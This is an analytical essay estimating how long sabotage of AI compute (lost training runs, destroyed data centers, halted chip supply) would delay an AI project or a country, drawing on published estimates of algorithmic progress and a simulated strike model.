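Whether a sabotaged project is catching up or advancing the frontier when it restarts depends on its lead. In the example, the project would have finished in month 4 but can't restart until month 9. If its closest competitor was three months behind, that competitor reaches the same level in month 7. The former leader then restarts by repeating what another developer has already done, and may be able to learn from that developer's model. If the project was two years ahead, no other developer has reached that level by month 9, so it has no stronger model to learn from. Sabotage could therefore delay a project with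 a long lead for longer than one with close competitors, even if the physical damage were identical.

### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 estimate assumed that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. The researchers tested whether algorithmic progress had also changed how quickly performance improves with scale, and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained the old and new designs themselves and reached a very different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

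They first reversed individual improvements in modern language models, one at a time, to measure how much extra compute each reversal required. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times. All the innovations the team could test or find in the literature improved efficiency less than a hundredfold at small scale, but the 2024 study had implied about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

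The team then trained Transformers and their predecessors, LSTMs, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a 29th to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the team estimated that switching to Transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data cut it another 3.7-fold at that scale. In total, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or 2.1-fold a year. These two changes made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. But the estimates for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation, because the largest model the team trained had 29 million parameters.

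If this is right, much of the measured algorithmic progress since 2017 came from training Transformers at larger scale. For example, if a developer trains ever larger models with a design that is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, its algorithmic efficiency seems to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the design's advantage over LSTMs increases with the size of the training run. Its efficiency compared with ordinary Transformers stays the same.

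A sabotaged project already used Transformers and balanced its data, and the run it repeats is no larger than the one it lost, so waiting gains it nothing more from either change. The relevant improvement is between the methods it used for the lost run and those it can use when it restarts, at the same scale. A trend that begins with the LSTMs of 2012 could greatly overstate that improvement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also calls the usual fixed multiplier the wrong model, because past gains have favored large runs. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms stop helping once a project has too little compute to exploit them. In that case, a project that restarts on a smaller cluster would lose some of the benefit of new methods as well as computing power.

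### How much of it is data

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further than Gundlach's team. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected data balance, core training methods have probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This number is an informed guess, since the author wrote the post quickly and claims no expertise in training language models. The post's division of progress into kinds is more useful, because some kinds would survive an attack better than others.

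The post applies this division to nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a possible breakdown: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better training methods, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the machines, and eightfold from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gains amount to 1.9-fold a year, with better data contributing the most.

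Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from February 2026, expresses more confidence that progress is fast. It describes severalfold yearly gains, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, so the term "algorithmic progress" may be inaccurate.

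Developers' estimates may count some gains twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold. The post gives an example of how such a number could be inflated. A company buys more chips, and the larger cluster at first runs at only 40 percent of its theoretical speed, down from 60 percent before the expansion. Engineers then get it back to 60 percent. If they record this as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, they are counting computing power that the company had already bought. After an attack, a project that moves to unfamiliar chips would have to repeat this work before its new run reached full speed.

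### Which gains reach a stopped project

All these rates describe an industry that keeps working. A project that has lost its chips can still read other people's papers, but it may not be able to get their unpublished methods or data.

The best available evidence on this is indirect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that techniques developers share and techniques one developer keeps to itself are equally important for efficiency gains below the frontier. Suppose each therefore accounts for half of yearly progress on a logarithmic scale, and the stopped project gets only the shared half. A threefold yearly gain then shrinks to 1.7-fold, and the effective delay in the six-month case rises from 6.8 to about 7.6 months. A sixfold gain shrinks to 2.4-fold, and the delay rises from 6.0 to 7.0 months. This is only a rough correction, because the study compared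 developers with one another and did not follow one through a stoppage.

The project's own research can supply some of the other half. How much it supplies depends mainly on whether its research chips survive. If data is as important as Epoch AI suspects, though, some of the work could continue without many chips. The staff could still clean up existing text, decide what to leave out and hire experts to write training examples. But producing synthetic data requires running large models, and a team that can't train anything has trouble finding out whether its new data is better.

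AI companies also learn each other's secrets when employees change jobs and when spies steal code and data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the organization's work, mentions distillation and talent as possible ways for Chinese and open-model companies to compete with the frontier. Neither requires the follower to have discovered the methods itself, but nobody seems to have measured how much a stopped project would gain from them. Both would help a follower more than a leader, which has less to copy.

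A project that loses a data center keeps its engineers' knowledge as long as they stay. If they leave during a long outage, the project may restart with worse methods than the published literature would suggest, because much of the knowledge needed for a large training run comes from practical experience.

### What the dispute changes

The table applies the disputed rates to the four-month run, which is interrupted after three months and loses all its work. It includes only gains from better algorithms and assumes the project gets their full benefit. Better chips would shorten the delays somewhat, and the delays would be longer if the project couldn't use some of the new algorithms.

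| Yearly gain in algorithms | Source of the rate | Delay after a two-week outage | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core methods only | 3.2 months | 8.3 months | 25.2 months |
| 2.5x | Tadepalli, pooled | 2.6 months | 7.0 months | 23.5 months |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models*, rounded | 2.4 months | 6.8 months | 23.3 months |
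| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 1.9 months | 6.0 months | 23.1 months |
| 16x | MIRI, low end | 1.3 months | 5.5 months | 23.0 months |
| 60x | MIRI, high end | 0.7 months | 5.2 months | 23.0 months |

In the six-month case, raising the annual rate of progress from threefold to 60-fold shortens the delay by about 1.6 months. An attacker who overestimated the length of the outage by two months would make a slightly larger error. Lowering the rate from threefold to 1.3-fold, which assumes that core methods improve by only 30 percent a year, lengthens the delay by 1.5 months, almost as much as the 60-fold rate shortens it. The high rates have so little effect because the project can recover at most four months, and it already recovers more than half of that at threefold.

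If an attacker destroys every checkpoint and stops the project for two weeks, the delay ranges from 0.7 to 3.2 months, depending on the disputed rate of improvement. But an attack that stops the project so briefly is unlikely to destroy every checkpoint. If the latest one survives, the project resumes its old run on the same chips and finishes two weeks late at any rate in the table. Starting over would be slower even at the 60-fold rate, because a fresh run would take 1.2 months and the old one has only a month to go. After a short outage, the rate matters mainly when the attacker has secretly corrupted the model and the old checkpoints are useless.

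If a checkpoint survives, the disagreement over how fast algorithms improve also matters less in the six-month case. Finishing the old run with the same methods and equally fast chips gives a six-month delay. Starting again is quicker only if algorithms improve more than about 6.3-fold a year. Estimates from 1.3-fold to sixfold therefore all give a six-month delay, and the highest estimate, which is above that threshold, shortens it by less than a month.

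Estimates of the delay vary more with the assumed rate of progress when runs are longer. If an eight-month run loses three months of work and then stops for six months, the delay is 7.6 months at 1.3-fold annual progress, 4.5 months at threefold and 1.4 months at 60-fold. Estimating the delay for a run of that length therefore requires a better estimate of algorithmic progress than anyone has published.

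For the four-month run and a two-year outage, threefold and 60-fold progress give delays that differ by about ten days. Only the lowest rate makes a larger difference, adding two months to a delay of roughly two years. With a delay that long, nearly all of the uncertainty is about when the project gets its chips back and what its researchers manage to do without them.

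## How losing compute slows research

The restart formula assumes that methods keep improving while a project stands idle. But researchers improve algorithms by testing ideas, mostly by training models and comparing the results, which requires chips. If an attack takes those chips as well, the project may restart with much the same methods it had before, in which case the formula would overstate the recovery.

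### Training chips and research chips

An attack on the training cluster alone leaves most research running, since Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing. Final runs' share of the actual computation would be higher, because research experiments use chips less efficiently, with more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. The estimate is also an average over a year, and a final run may occupy a much larger share of the chips while it is under way.

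Suppose again that the project loses everything three months into its four-month run and can't restart for another six months, and that its methods normally improve threefold a year. If research continues through the outage, the effective delay is 6.8 months. If research stops completely and no outside methods reach the project, the delay is 8.0 months. If the project keeps enough chips to do research at a third of its usual speed, the delay is about 7.5 months.

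So losing the research chips adds little more than a month to the interrupted model's delay. The loss affects later models more, because after six months without research, the project starts each of them with methods six months older than planned, unless it can get newer ones elsewhere.

It is uncertain how much a sabotaged project could gain from other developers' ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas are unlikely to let developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute catch up. Even a developer that instantly knew how a rival's new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would move further ahead in that time.

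### Effective compute as a flow

Most models of AI progress calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training operations a developer has performed by the efficiency of its current methods. This works reasonably well while compute and efficiency grow smoothly, but not after a sudden loss of chips. An attack reduces the operations a project can perform afterward, but doesn't affect the operations it has already performed or the AI models they produced.

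Suppose a project has accumulated 100 units of effective compute and performs 100 units' worth of operations a year. An attack destroys 90 percent of its chips, so it now performs only 10 units' worth a year. Over the next year, its methods steadily become twice as efficient.

Representing the attack as a 90 percent cut to the accumulated total overstates the damage. The project would drop to 10 units overnight, as if it had lost its best model, but it still has that model and can keep training it or use it for research.

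The other way is to leave the total intact and let it grow more slowly. After a year the project has performed 110 units of operations, and doubling their value gives 220 units. This understates the damage because it applies the new methods to training that the project finished before they were invented. A project has to train with a better method to benefit from it, and this project can now train at only a tenth of its old rate.

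A 2026 modification of the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI development might speed up as AI takes over research, avoids both errors. It values each operation at the efficiency of the methods in use when the project performs it, so later methods don't raise the value of past training. In the example, efficiency averages 1.5 over the year, so the year's 10 operations add about 15 units and bring the project's total to 115.

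### The slowdown factor

Let *T* be the number of training operations a project can perform in a year, *S* the efficiency of its methods and *E* its accumulated effective compute. The project adds *T* × *S* units a year, so effective compute grows at the rate

growth of *E* = *T* × *S* / *E*.

If the project loses 90 percent of its chips, the growth rate of its effective compute immediately falls by 90 percent. The rate then recovers somewhat, because each remaining operation becomes more valuable as methods improve. If the number of chips stays fixed, effective compute eventually grows at the same rate as efficiency.

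How fast efficiency grows depends on research:

growth of *S* = *R* / *S*<sup>b</sup>,

where *R* is research effort and *b* measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If *b* is 1, a project whose methods are already twice as good needs twice the effort to improve them by another 10 percent.

We can compare an intact project with a damaged one when both have the same effective compute. The attack has divided the damaged project's compute by *k* and its research effort by *m*. We want to find the factor *N* by which its progress is slower. (*N* no longer means the length of a run.)

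Since the damaged project has 1/*k* of the chips but progresses at 1/*N* of the speed, the first equation requires its methods to be *k*/*N* times as good as the intact project's. It has had to make up for missing chips with better methods. The second equation gives the price. Its research is slower by a factor of *m* because it has less to work with, and by a further factor of (*k*/*N*)<sup>b</sup> because it is looking for harder improvements. Therefore

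*N* = *m* × (*k*/*N*)<sup>b</sup>, which gives *N* = (*m* × *k*<sup>b</sup>)<sup>1/(1+b)</sup>.

The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If improvements hardly get harder to find, *b* is near zero and *N* is close to *m*, so only the loss of research effort matters. If they get harder very quickly, *N* approaches *k*. Better methods then can't make up for missing chips, and a project with a tenth of the compute progresses at a tenth of the speed.

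If a project loses 90 percent of its compute, *k* is 10. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes in its scenario of AI development. Then *m* is 3.16, and with *b* equal to 1, *N* is the square root of 31.6, or about 5.6. When the damaged project reaches a given capability level, its methods are 1.8 times as good as the intact project's were at that level, and it progresses at less than a fifth of the speed. Halving *b* lowers *N* to 4.6, and doubling it raises *N* to 6.8.

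Simulations with the modified AI Futures Model gave a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The timing of the cut made little difference. Most of the uncertainty came from the current rate of progress in algorithms, on which published estimates disagree widely. The other important input, how strongly research depends on compute for experiments, came from a poll of AI researchers.

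The model also treats all of AI development as one continuous training run. A real project sometimes has to train a new AI model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips, so such a cut might slow the project more than sixfold.

### From a slowdown to a delay

The sixfold figure compares a project whose compute stays constant with one that permanently loses 90 percent of its compute. If the first project would need one year to reach some capability, the second would need about six, a delay of five years. The restart formula gives much shorter delays for an outage of a few months.

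If the project gets its chips back, the delay is much shorter. Suppose it loses 90 percent of them for one year, and research slows by a factor of 3.16. The project does 3.8 months' worth of research that year, so its methods fall 8.2 months behind. Its models are almost 11 months behind at first, because it has also trained very little. But once the chips return, it has better methods than the intact project had at the same capability level, so it progresses faster for a while. The delay shrinks toward 8.2 months but not below, because the project resumes its research without catching up on what it missed.

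A delayed project can progress faster if its computing budget keeps growing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a lab that normally spends half its compute on research that improves capabilities. If the lab starts a year late, it has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original research path with an eighth of it. If it still spends half, research goes twice as fast as it originally did at the same stage. But a sabotaged project gets this benefit only if it can still buy the chips.

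The project might also lose 90 percent of its chips permanently and then expand at the normal pace from what is left. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a way to estimate the delay in that case. They measure capability by the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, algorithms improve only through compute for experiments, so if compute grows half as fast, task length does too. When research staff are included, task length grows about 45 percent more slowly, rather than 50 percent.

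Under those assumptions, a project that drops to a tenth of its compute and then grows at the old rate eventually follows its original path with a fixed lag. The lag is the time compute takes to grow tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI chips. At that rate, the lag would be about 23 months, and destroying half the chips would delay the project by about seven months.

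The evidence for this model is thin. Task length and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did the number of researchers and much else, so it is impossible to tell from the trends which of them drove progress. Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction on two families of models, and it held reasonably well. But they tested only the benefit of training with more compute, not how research responds to losing compute.

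### How much compute new methods have needed

The case for a large slowdown depends on research needing a lot of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that much of the research has not needed a lot. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop.

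The paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a machine with eight chips. One modern chip could do that in just over a day. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though researchers had to test some of them on large clusters. Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if no one had been able to use more compute than GPT-2's training took, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

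On this evidence, a project that loses 90 percent of its chips could still run most of the experiments that matter. But the compute needed to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that took almost no operations. Barnett's trends imply that by 2028 a typical innovation will take 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about 1,000 H100s running for a month. A project that fell from 100,000 H100s to 10,000 could still run ten experiments of that size at once.

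But published experiments account for only part of the compute that research uses. Barnett could not count failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, or anything that companies kept secret. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on its final runs, so the successful experiments in papers were probably not most of what it needed. But its researchers had compute to spare, and Barnett expects researchers with less compute to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier.

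Counting innovations also gives them equal weight, though some are more useful than others. The switch to Transformers, which accounts for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, took little compute to invent, but its advantage grows with scale. They estimate a gain of about 77-fold at the amount of compute that notable models typically used in 2017, far more than in their own small experiments. A project with few chips could therefore know all the best methods and still benefit much less from them.

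*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the opposite possibility, that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. If so, a project short of chips could look for methods that suit small clusters. It would probably need time to find them, since nobody has had much reason to look.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

An attack on a data center usually leaves the staff unharmed. Research slows only moderately if they can make up for the missing chips by choosing experiments more carefully, but if every new idea needs a large experiment to confirm it, they will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

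Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and labor replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution measures the strength of this response. It is zero if neither can replace the other and above one if they replace each other easily.

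Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips at 2.58, which would mean that one can readily replace the other. They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, so each experiment takes more compute as the models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, a value that is impossible in their theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

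Neither estimate is very reliable. Both come from 27 observations, and the companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, and the estimate is supposed to measure how companies respond when that number changes.

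*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a middle case in which 1 percent more compute raises research effort by about two-thirds of a percent. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite the same work but apply the two-thirds figure to labor instead. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula in which chips and researchers are mild complements. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up algorithmic progress only about 30-fold with today's chips.

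The table applies these assumptions to a project that loses 90 percent of its compute and none of its staff, with *b* equal to 1.

| How research depends on compute | Research effort falls by a factor of | Progress slows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent more compute adds one-third of a percent | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Good substitutes (elasticity 2.58) | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Mild complements | 3.6 | 6.0 |
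| 1 percent more compute adds two-thirds of a percent | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| No substitution | 10 | 10 |

Research effort varies nearly fivefold across the table, but the final slowdown varies only about twofold. In every row, the project has also lost 90 percent of its training compute.

These formulas become unreliable when a project loses nearly all its compute. Taken literally, the estimate of 2.58 implies that researchers with no chips could still work at a sixth of their normal speed. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and measuring what they achieve. That would be the most direct evidence on sabotage short of an attack, but a company would have to be willing to give some of its teams too little compute.

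### When AI systems do the research

The table assumes that the researchers are people, but AI now does some of the research. Because AI runs on chips, an attack on a project's chips reduces its research labor as well as the number of experiments it can run. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share is unknown and was probably tiny.

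The more of its research a project automates, the faster it moves, but the more it slows when it loses chips. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that AI can perform and tasks that only people can, and assumes that neither kind can easily replace the other. It leaves out compute for experiments. Suppose a project's chips can do as much work on the automated tasks as 20 times its human staff. If AI can perform 20 percent of the tasks, losing 90 percent of the chips reduces research output by only about 7 percent, because the human tasks already limited its progress. If AI can perform 80 percent of the tasks, the same loss reduces output by about 80 percent.

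It also gives the project ways to recover. Its AI researchers can resume work on any suitable chips the project can rent, as long as a copy of the model survives somewhere. Better methods let the same chips run more of these AI researchers. The AI researchers might also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully. In the modified AI Futures Model, however, experiments still limit research so much that losing AI labor matters less as automation advances.

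The newest model is a research tool, so destroying a training run also slows the work that would have used the resulting model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows a rough estimate of this loss. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points on the index. That figure is probably too high, but if it is right, each point raises productivity by about 9 percent. The example of skipping a lost model assumed that preparations without it go 20 percent slower. At 9 percent a point, that assumption requires the lost model to be about two and a half points better than the one the project still has.

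For AI progress to keep accelerating without additional chips or people, each point would have to add about 15 percent to research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore concludes that progress has not yet reached that threshold, though its authors think the effect is getting stronger. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, progress sustains its own acceleration, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

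Below that threshold, a project with a fixed number of chips progresses more and more slowly, so an attacker can hold it back for a long time by keeping it from getting more. Above the threshold, the project could accelerate even on the chips that survive an attack. The attack would still delay it, and the delay would be longer if fewer chips survived, but preventing the project from buying new chips would no longer be enough to stop it.

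## Simulated attacks on a country's compute

A project that loses its data center can turn to other chips in the same country, and new ones arrive every month. To delay the project for long, an attacker would have to destroy a large share of the country's compute and then stop the country from replacing it. Preventing replacement matters because AI compute grows so fast that most of the chips a country will use two years from now have not been made yet.

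### Stock and replacement

Suppose a country's installed computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so its effective compute grows ninefold a year. For simplicity, assume also that the country reaches a capability level as soon as the effective compute of its installed chips passes some threshold, ignoring training time.

An attack destroys 90 percent of the chips, and the country never makes up the loss. The stock keeps tripling, but it always stays at a tenth of its planned size. To reach any later level, effective compute must grow by an extra factor of ten, which takes

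ln 10 / ln 9 ≈ 1.05 years,

or about 12.6 months. If the attack destroys half the chips, the extra factor is two and the delay is about 3.8 months. If it destroys 99 percent, the factor is a hundred and the delay is about 25 months.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* allows a rough check. It puts American compute at ten times China's and equates that advantage with a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The 12.6 months fall near the bottom of that range. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the article also says that most advances in methods spread quickly between the two countries, so the side with fewer chips still gets the new algorithms.

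The arithmetic also assumes that the attack doesn't slow algorithmic progress, even though the country's researchers have lost nine-tenths of the chips they use for experiments. If algorithmic progress depended only on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay would double to about 25 months.

The assumption that the country never makes up the loss is also strong, because destroying existing chips does not cancel orders for new ones. If every planned delivery still arrives, the country would have 2.1 times its present stock one year after the attack, compared with three times without it. After two years, it would have 8.1 times its present stock instead of nine times. The loss stays the same size, so it becomes a smaller share of the stock as the stock grows.

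If the country would have reached a level in *u* years without the attack, it now reaches it after *t* years, where

(3<sup>t</sup> − 0.9) × 3<sup>t</sup> = 9<sup>u</sup>.

The delay is less than five months for a level the country was about to reach on the day of the attack, about 1.6 months for a level one year away, and about half a month for a level two years away. Destroying 90 percent of everything installed can therefore delay the country by either a year or a couple of weeks, depending on what happens to the replacements.

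### Stopping the replacements

An attacker could instead cut off the supply of new chips and leave the installed ones alone. During the halt, only algorithms improve, so effective compute grows threefold a year instead of ninefold. That is half the usual speed on a logarithmic scale, so levels of effective compute reached after the halt are delayed by half its length. A 20-month halt delays them by ten months. If a level was less than ten months away when that halt began, the country reaches it before the halt ends, but takes twice as long as it otherwise would have.

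The 20-month figure comes from *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post about how a war over Taiwan would affect AI. It cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. It also cites a far more pessimistic prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The post describes its own analysis as mostly speculation and calls for proper modeling.

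A quick recovery seems unlikely because it would involve so many steps. Nvidia would have to bid for space at another manufacturer, such as Samsung, which would first have to get out of contracts with other customers. Engineers would then have to adapt the chip designs to the new factory's rules, make new masks (the stencils that carry a design onto silicon) and fix early production faults. TSMC's other customers would be looking for a new manufacturer at the same time, so someone would also have to build more factories.

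But the length of the halt matters less if the level is close. A 20-month halt delays a level one year away by ten months, and a 15-year halt delays it by twelve, because better algorithms alone would be enough to reach it after two years. For a level five years away, the same halts cause delays of ten months and five years.

The table combines the two kinds of attack. In every row, algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and deliveries after the halt follow the original schedule, 20 months late.

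| Attack | Level 6 months away | Level 1 year away | Level 2 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed compute destroyed once | 2.8 months | 1.6 months | 0.5 months |
| No new chips for 20 months | 6 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Both | 16.7 months | 14.0 months | 11.4 months |
| 90% destroyed, then 90% of every delivery | 12.6 months | 12.6 months | 12.6 months |
| The same, after a 20-month halt in supply | 22.6 months | 22.6 months | 22.6 months |

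For a level six months away, the combined attack delays the country by almost twice as much as its two parts added together. A country that loses only its installed chips soon gets new ones, and one that is cut off only from new chips can still use those it has, but the combined attack prevents both. For a level two years away, the combined attack causes little more delay than the two parts added together, because the installed chips would have been a small part of the total by then.

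If an attacker destroys 90 percent of a country's stock of chips and then 90 percent of every delivery, the country always has exactly a tenth of the compute it planned to have. The 12.6-month delay for a permanent loss therefore applies to a sustained attack, not a single one.

### The strike model

A 2026 simulation replaces these fixed growth rates with forecasts. Its author has ties to the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, but did not write on the center's behalf. A paper describes the method, and the author also published the code and an interactive version, so anyone can change the assumptions.

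The simulation starts from a target, the effective compute needed to train a certain kind of AI. The targets correspond to milestones from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures Model, such as superintelligence or an AI that surpasses human AI researchers. The attacker tries to keep the defender from training a model with that much effective compute for as long as possible.

The simulation uses Romeo Dean's forecast of the growth of the world's AI compute. It uses two Epoch AI datasets to estimate each country's share and how its compute is distributed among large clusters. Data on China are sparse, so the simulation starts from separate estimates that give China about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. It lowers that share to 9 percent by the date of the attack, assuming that the United States will have partly closed off China's legal imports, smuggling and remote use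 of foreign chips.

In the simulation, algorithms improve according to the research equation of the AI Futures Model, so an attack on compute also slows research. This strongly affects the results because the author expects hardware to increase effective compute by at most another factor of 1,000 by 2030, with better algorithms supplying the rest of the growth.

A simulated attack changes the forecast of the country's compute. The simulation runs the research equation on the original and changed forecasts, and the effective delay for the whole country is the difference between the dates at which the two runs reach the target. The attacks varied in the share of national compute destroyed, whether the supply of chips also stopped, whether the destruction continued, and whether the government gave the surviving chips to a single company.

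### What the simulated attacks achieved

In the simulations, a single attack that destroyed 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute had very little effect on when it reached superintelligence. This is because each year adds more new compute than the year before, as factories make more chips and each chip becomes more powerful, so the new compute soon outweighs the loss.

In the simulation, halting supply removed more than 90 percent of new compute for years, and the largest delay it caused was nearly ten times the largest from destroying installed chips. The fixed-rate arithmetic gives ratios of about six and eighteen for levels one and two years away, so the finding that halting supply causes much longer delays does not depend on the details of the research equation. Most of the lost chips would have gone to the United States, but China's AI development would also suffer because it would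 have fewer chips to smuggle.

The delay from a supply attack depends heavily on its timing. A supply attack can only take away compute that has yet to arrive, so it is strongest when the defender is still far from its target. If compute triples every year, about 89 percent of the compute a country will have in two years is not yet installed. The share is 67 percent for one year ahead and 42 percent for six months. In the simulation, the attack's effect had dwindled by about the time developers built AI powerful enough to alarm a rival, because the defender already had most of the chips it needed.

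Combining the two attacks did not raise the largest delay by much, but the combined attack stayed effective for longer. Once most of the installed chips are gone, the defender depends on new ones again, so halting supply becomes effective again. The same pattern is stronger in the arithmetic, where halting supply alone delays a level six months away by only six months, but halting it after destroying 90 percent of the stock delays that level by nearly 17 months.

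Sustained destruction caused much longer delays. In this scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of installed compute, halts most of the supply, and then indefinitely destroys 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month. If a tenth of the planned chips leave the factories and a tenth of those survive, the country adds only 1 percent of the compute it had planned.

Losses of that size do disproportionate harm because each additional chip helps research less than the one before it. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a country that falls from 100 to 91 percent of its planned compute would lose less than 5 percent of its research speed. The same 9-point fall from 10 to 1 percent would eliminate more than two-thirds of its remaining speed.

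Even so, no simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. A lasting 90 percent cut in compute, which slows progress sixfold, would imply a delay of five years. The simulated delays are shorter partly because the sixfold figure assumes that the remaining compute never grows, whereas in the strike model a few new chips always get through.

The author concludes that attacks on compute can delay superintelligence but can't stop a determined state from developing it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage can stop progress.

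### Giving the surviving chips to one company

A country uses only part of its AI compute to build better AI. Several competing companies split the compute, and each uses some of its share to run models for customers. After an attack, the government could take most of the surviving chips and give them to the leading developer.

The strike model assumes that the government gives the company 90 percent of the surviving compute and of any compute built later. The company stops serving customers and uses all its chips to train models, run experiments and run AI researchers. Serving customers took up 37 percent of its compute at first and a smaller share over time.

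Suppose, for illustration, that the leading company owns a quarter of the country's compute before the attack. It uses 37 percent of its chips to serve customers, which leaves about 16 percent of the country's compute for research and training. The table compares this share with what the company has after the government centralizes the surviving chips.

| Share of national compute destroyed | The company's research compute, without centralization | With centralization |
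|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% of its former level | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 286% |
| None, supply halted | 100% | 571% |

After a 90 percent loss, the company has more than half the research compute it had before the attack. If the loss is permanent and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, its delay shrinks from 12.6 months to about three. After a 50 percent loss, the company has almost three times as much research compute as before. If the attacker only halted supply, the company gains as much compute as it would have from 19 months of ordinary growth, which nearly makes up for a 20-month halt.

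The simulation gave similar results. Centralizing compute in the month of the attack nearly canceled the delay from the combined attack and could turn weaker attacks into a gain for the defender. The author gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, meant to slow American AI, that alarms the United States government into giving the leading developer more compute than it would otherwise have had.

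However, centralization reduces the effective delay only to the extent that the attack caused the government to centralize. The author thinks the fears that would lead one state to attack would also lead the other to nationalize its compute, so the defender might have centralized its chips anyway. Centralization would then have sped up the project even without the attack, and would not offset the loss.

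The assumption that a government could do this within a month is optimistic. The surviving chips would be of different generations, in data centers with different owners, and many would be too far apart to train one large model together efficiently. They would be better suited to running experiments and AI systems that do research, which can be spread across many sites. Taking the chips from customers would also hurt the businesses that rely on them and end the revenue that pays for new data centers.

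Centralization also gives a company only a one-time gain. Once the company has nearly all the country's chips, its compute can grow only as fast as new chips arrive. A government that centralizes compute after a single attack may recover almost completely, but centralization does not restore growth under sustained destruction.

### From six months to seven and a half years

The author sums up the results as "a ballpark 1-5 year delay". That seems to conflict with the three-year limit and with the finding that destroying compute once has very little effect. In a comment elsewhere, the author gives an even wider range, with the delay falling from 7.5 years to six months.

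Timing probably explains most of the difference. The three-year limit applies to attacks in the last year before superintelligence, when the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. An attack several years earlier can cause a longer delay, mainly by stopping chips that the defender has not yet received. One would expect a fall from 7.5 years to six months if an attacker halted supply at later and later dates. The one-to-five-year range then roughly summarizes serious attacks at various dates, leaving out the weakest ones.

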